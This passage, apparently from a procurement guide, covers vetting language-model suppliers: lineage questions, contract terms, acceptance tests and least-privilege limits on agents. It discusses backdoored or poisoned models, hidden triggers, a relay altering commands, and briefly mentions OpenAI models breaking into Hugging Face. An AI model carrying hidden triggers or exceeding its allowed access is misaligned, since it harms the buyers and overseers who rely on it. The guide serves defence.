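| Integrity | "Who can change the weights, the serving software and the system prompt, who approves changes, and who outside the company has checked this?" | A recent outside report on this version, covering access records, fine-tuning data and a scan of the weights | A description of the approval process, and a promise to report break-ins and unauthorised changes | Assume that hidden behaviour is possible, and restrict what the model can do |

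A reseller can usually answer the identity question and part of the integrity question. The remaining questions have to go to the developer. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could produce the outside report in the last row if their agreements cover training records.

For Curlew 2, the developer would have to answer the lineage question by either naming the company whose weights it fine-tuned or putting a false statement in writing. The insurer should learn about the contractor from the answer to the training question. It still wouldn't learn about the secret reference code, but it could ask who had reviewed the contractor's examples.

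A refusal is only weak evidence that something is wrong. Most companies in the 2025 Transparency Index scored zero for describing their training data, so the developer of a sound model may well refuse too. The insurer then has to rely on the last column of the table.

### What governments tell buyers to ask

Eight security agencies address much of this in guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) published and last updated in March 2026. Its partners include the US NSA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The agencies pair each risk with a question for the vendor, such as how it ensures that nobody has maliciously tampered with its training data or model. They advise buyers to require a bill of materials and look for models with documented training sources.

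Some of their advice is weaker. They suggest fine-tuning or compressing a model to disrupt malicious changes, but neither reliably removed the backdoors in the experiments described earlier. They also call buying from reputable sources simple and effective, though they concede it doesn't remove all the risk.

An information sheet by the NSA (2025), CISA, the FBI and other agencies focuses on data. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), it recommends provenance checks and digital signatures for all third-party datasets, and tells organisations to have vendors verify that their data is intact and lawfully sourced. It also recommends screening data for malicious material. According to CPO Magazine, such screening is impractical for models trained on the whole web, but practical for smaller, single-purpose systems. For example, if an insurer pays to fine-tune a model on 2,000 of its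 own claim letters, its staff can read every letter.

In May 2026, CISA and its G7 partners published a list of minimum elements for an AI bill of materials. These include model lineage, training properties and dataset provenance, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). The agencies stress that the elements are not mandatory, SecurityWeek reports. But *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from the French agency ANSSI, presents the list as a guide to what buyers can reasonably expect, so the insurer can cite it if a supplier calls the lineage question excessive.

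US federal agencies have more specific instructions. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memo from the White House budget office, requires them to ask every seller of a language model for an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. They may go further and ask about:

- pretraining and post-training steps that affect factual accuracy
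- system prompts and content filters
- any training done outside the United States, with the country and type of work
- any fine-tuning, system prompts or filters added by a seller that didn't develop the model

The third item should have revealed the Chinese base of a product like Composer 2, although neither list explicitly includes the base model. The last item covers changes that a developer's documents would leave out. Vought also warns that resellers can often supply less information than developers, and advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as weights. The memo is meant to prevent political bias and limits extra requests to matters relevant to that purpose, so an agency worried about backdoors needs to find authority for its requests elsewhere.

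### Contract terms

The answers describe the model on the day they are given, so the contract has to cover what happens afterwards. According to 商傳媒's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the law usually treats an AI model as a service, so warranty rules written for goods are hard to apply and the buyer depends on clear contract wording.

| Term | What to ask for | What large providers have published |
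|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | The same weights, precision and settings until an agreed date, with no substitute unless the customer consents | Anthropic keeps the weights fixed for each model ID but may change routing, classifiers and sampling. OpenAI moves some names, such as "chat-latest", to newer models. OpenRouter lets customers forbid substitutes and filter by precision |
| Notice of changes | 30 days before a planned change to the model, system prompt or filters, and 72 hours after discovering an unplanned one | OpenAI announced a September bug fix that changed how two models handled images under the same names. Anthropic's fallback responses name the substitute model |
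| Base model and subcontractors | The names of all base and teacher models, and of every company that fine-tunes, hosts or relays | EU summaries should name some base models. Google Cloud labels Claude as managed by Anthropic or by Google |
| Audit rights | Inspection of training and access records once a year and after any incident, by the customer or an agreed auditor | Anthropic and OpenAI give selected evaluators access by private agreement, which doesn't entitle a customer to send its own |

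The published documents help most with the first term. A buyer would have to negotiate most of the other terms, and a customer who signs up online with a credit card has little chance of doing that.

The US government has more bargaining power. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for federal agencies, issued a standard clause for language models that took effect on 19 October 2026. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause overrides conflicting terms of service and gives contractors 72 hours to report a material violation.

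Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that a contractor also has seven calendar days to disclose a material change that makes the model's outputs more biased or less truthful, degrades its performance or weakens its safeguards. This is narrower than the notice term in the table because it leaves out changes the contractor believes are harmless. An agency could also use the altered model for a week before hearing about a change. No notice clause covers a fault the provider hasn't noticed, as with Anthropic's 2025 bugs in their first weeks.

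The clause also lets the government run automated tests on a model and suspend its use at any time. Those tests can find bias or falling accuracy, but they can't replace an audit of training records.

Its treatment of subcontractors leaves a larger gap. The contractor must use its best efforts to vet them, but the final text counts a supplier as a subcontractor only if it handles government data. Nvidia had argued for this approach during the consultation, saying that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". This is sensible for privacy, but the definition would exclude the company that pretrained the base model and the person who planted the reference code in Curlew 2 before any customer sent a letter.

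In its June draft, GSA asked whether its terms dealt adequately with foreign owners who might covertly alter a model without changing the contracting company, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Under the same draft, contractors didn't have to disclose source code, weights or trade secrets, which an investigator would need to find such an alteration.

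Vought tells federal agencies to label their information requirements as material to eligibility and payment, which makes it easier to end the contract if the seller won't fix a problem. A private buyer such as the insurer could similarly ask for the right to leave without a penalty if any of the four answers turns out to be false.

### An acceptance test, and repeating it

Whatever the contract promises, the insurer needs its own record of how the model behaved when it was approved. It could build one as follows:

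1. Choose 300 real claim letters, including long, badly scanned and unusual ones. Staff write down what each summary must contain, working from the claimant's whole file and not just the letter.
2. Add a set of short questions whose answers differ between models, such as the favourite-number questions described earlier.
3. Decide the pass mark before running anything.
4. Run everything twice through the finished system, with its real prompts and tools. The difference between the two runs shows how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.
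5. Store the answers with the date, settings, token counts and returned model name, somewhere that neither the provider nor the model can write to. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that a comparison is worthless if someone has tampered with the reference data.
6. Repeat the short questions daily and the letters weekly, and run everything again after any announced change.

Reusing the same letters makes the test more sensitive. Suppose the model handled 285 of the 300 correctly at acceptance and 275 this week. With two different sets of letters, chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about 5% of the time. With the same set, the insurer can look at only the letters whose result changed. If 12 went from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, the chance of a split at least that bad from random variation is

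(91 + 14 + 1) / 2^14 ≈ 0.6%

The numbers in the bracket count the ways in which 12, 13 or all 14 changes could be for the worse.

Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A weekly test with a 1% false alarm rate has a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If the insurer reruns the test on fresh answers before acting, and the two runs' errors are independent, the chance of acting on a false alarm that year is about 0.5%. After a confirmed failure, the insurer should ask the provider what changed and, if it can, return to the last approved version while it waits for an answer.

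A provider that logs requests could learn to recognise a fixed set of questions, so the insurer should hold back about a third of its letters and swap some of them in each month.

The agencies also recommend a model registry, which is a list of the exact versions that have passed. An entry for Curlew 2 would include the host, precision, system prompt, test date and permitted uses. If the insurer also records the version with each summary, it can later identify the summaries produced by a faulty version. This record could also matter in court because, according to 商傳媒, American and Indian evidence rules require a party to identify the system that produced an electronic record, which is difficult if a router selected the model and nobody recorded its name.

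These tests can catch a swapped model, a serving bug or a new hidden prompt, but they can't catch a backdoor if none of the letters contain its trigger.

### Limiting what the model can do

The expected loss from a hidden fault is the chance that it exists and is triggered, multiplied by the damage it would do. The deployer can still limit the damage if testing can't reduce that chance.

The main principle is least privilege, which means giving software only the permissions its task requires. A claims summariser that reads one letter and returns text doesn't need permission to search the customer database, send email or approve a payment. The deployer can also run an agent on a disposable machine, issue it short-lived passwords, and block every network address that isn't on an approved list.

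As the relay tests showed, the deployer's own software has to enforce these limits. Blocking unapproved addresses would have kept Hu and colleagues' planted command from downloading its script. But an attacker could put the script on an approved site, such as a popular code repository, and network limits don't stop an agent from writing subtly insecure code.

### A marketing-text tool

A chain of garden centres wants a model to draft product descriptions and newsletters. It gives the model a product's name, price and features. An employee edits every draft before publication, and the model has no access to customer data or other systems.

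If the provider swaps in a cheaper model, the drafts get worse and the editor complains or switches providers. The company should check whether the model's licence allows commercial use, but otherwise the base model makes little difference to a paragraph about roses. Poisoned training data could make the model favour one brand of lawnmower, so the company might ask the model to compare the brands the company sells. A hidden trigger could at worst produce an offensive or false sentence, which the editor would probably delete.

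A well-known provider's reputation is enough here, because customers notice most of the faults that matter. The company can choose a fixed model ID, check 30 drafts against the product sheets, and keep the drafts for comparison. It doesn't need to send the four questions. The company would have to reconsider if it let the tool publish without an editor or connected the tool to the customer list.

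### An agent that runs commands

A software company wants to run a coding agent on its engineers' laptops and on the server that builds its product. The agent would read bug reports and web pages, edit code and run shell commands, using the engineers' passwords.

The company should buy from the developer or a documented cloud service and avoid any relay, which could alter a command in a reply. It should insist on a fixed model version and turn off fallbacks, or at least record them. If the provider can't meet the minimum standard for identity, the company should choose another provider.

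The company should also send the lineage and training questions, because a backdoor can come from the base model or the fine-tuning data. Good answers would help it trace the problem if someone later found a poisoned dataset, but they would not rule out a backdoor. The agent's popularity would not rule one out either, because the trigger could be a file path containing the company's name, which other users would be unlikely to have.

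Suppose the company puts the chance of such an attack at one in 1,000 a year, and the damage from an intruder on its build server at $20 million. The expected loss is $20,000 a year. If the agent instead works on a copy of the code in a disposable machine, with no production passwords and an approved list of addresses, the damage might be $200,000 and the expected loss $200 a year. For the garden centres, the same odds and a $5,000 newsletter recall give an expected loss of $5 a year.

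The company can therefore use the agent, but not as it planned. Engineers should review the agent's code before merging it, and a person should approve any command that reaches outside the disposable machine. These limits would also help against an agent with no backdoor, like the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face.

### The cost for small firms

A firm with ten employees might object that all this costs more than it saves. Forty hours of work at $60 an hour comes to $2,400, which is far too much to spend to avoid an expected loss of $5. The firm also can't negotiate the provider's standard terms, and a large developer may never answer its letter.

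The objection is right about the full procedure for low-risk uses and mostly right about questionnaires, but it is weaker for agents. A small firm may have less to lose than the software company, but an intruder who deletes its files and backups could put it out of business. If that would cost $500,000, the same one-in-1,000 chance gives an expected loss of $500 a year. The full procedure would still cost too much, but moving the agent to a separate machine without important passwords takes half a day and costs $240, and the protection lasts for years.

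Some of the most useful measures take little time or money. Choosing a fixed model ID takes minutes. Bruckner's survey of one-word answers cost about 21 cents per model, so the main burden of an identity test is the time to set it up. A small firm can also use other people's work, such as the public grades for EU training summaries. It may eventually benefit from the terms that government buyers negotiate, although providers don't have to offer those terms to everyone.
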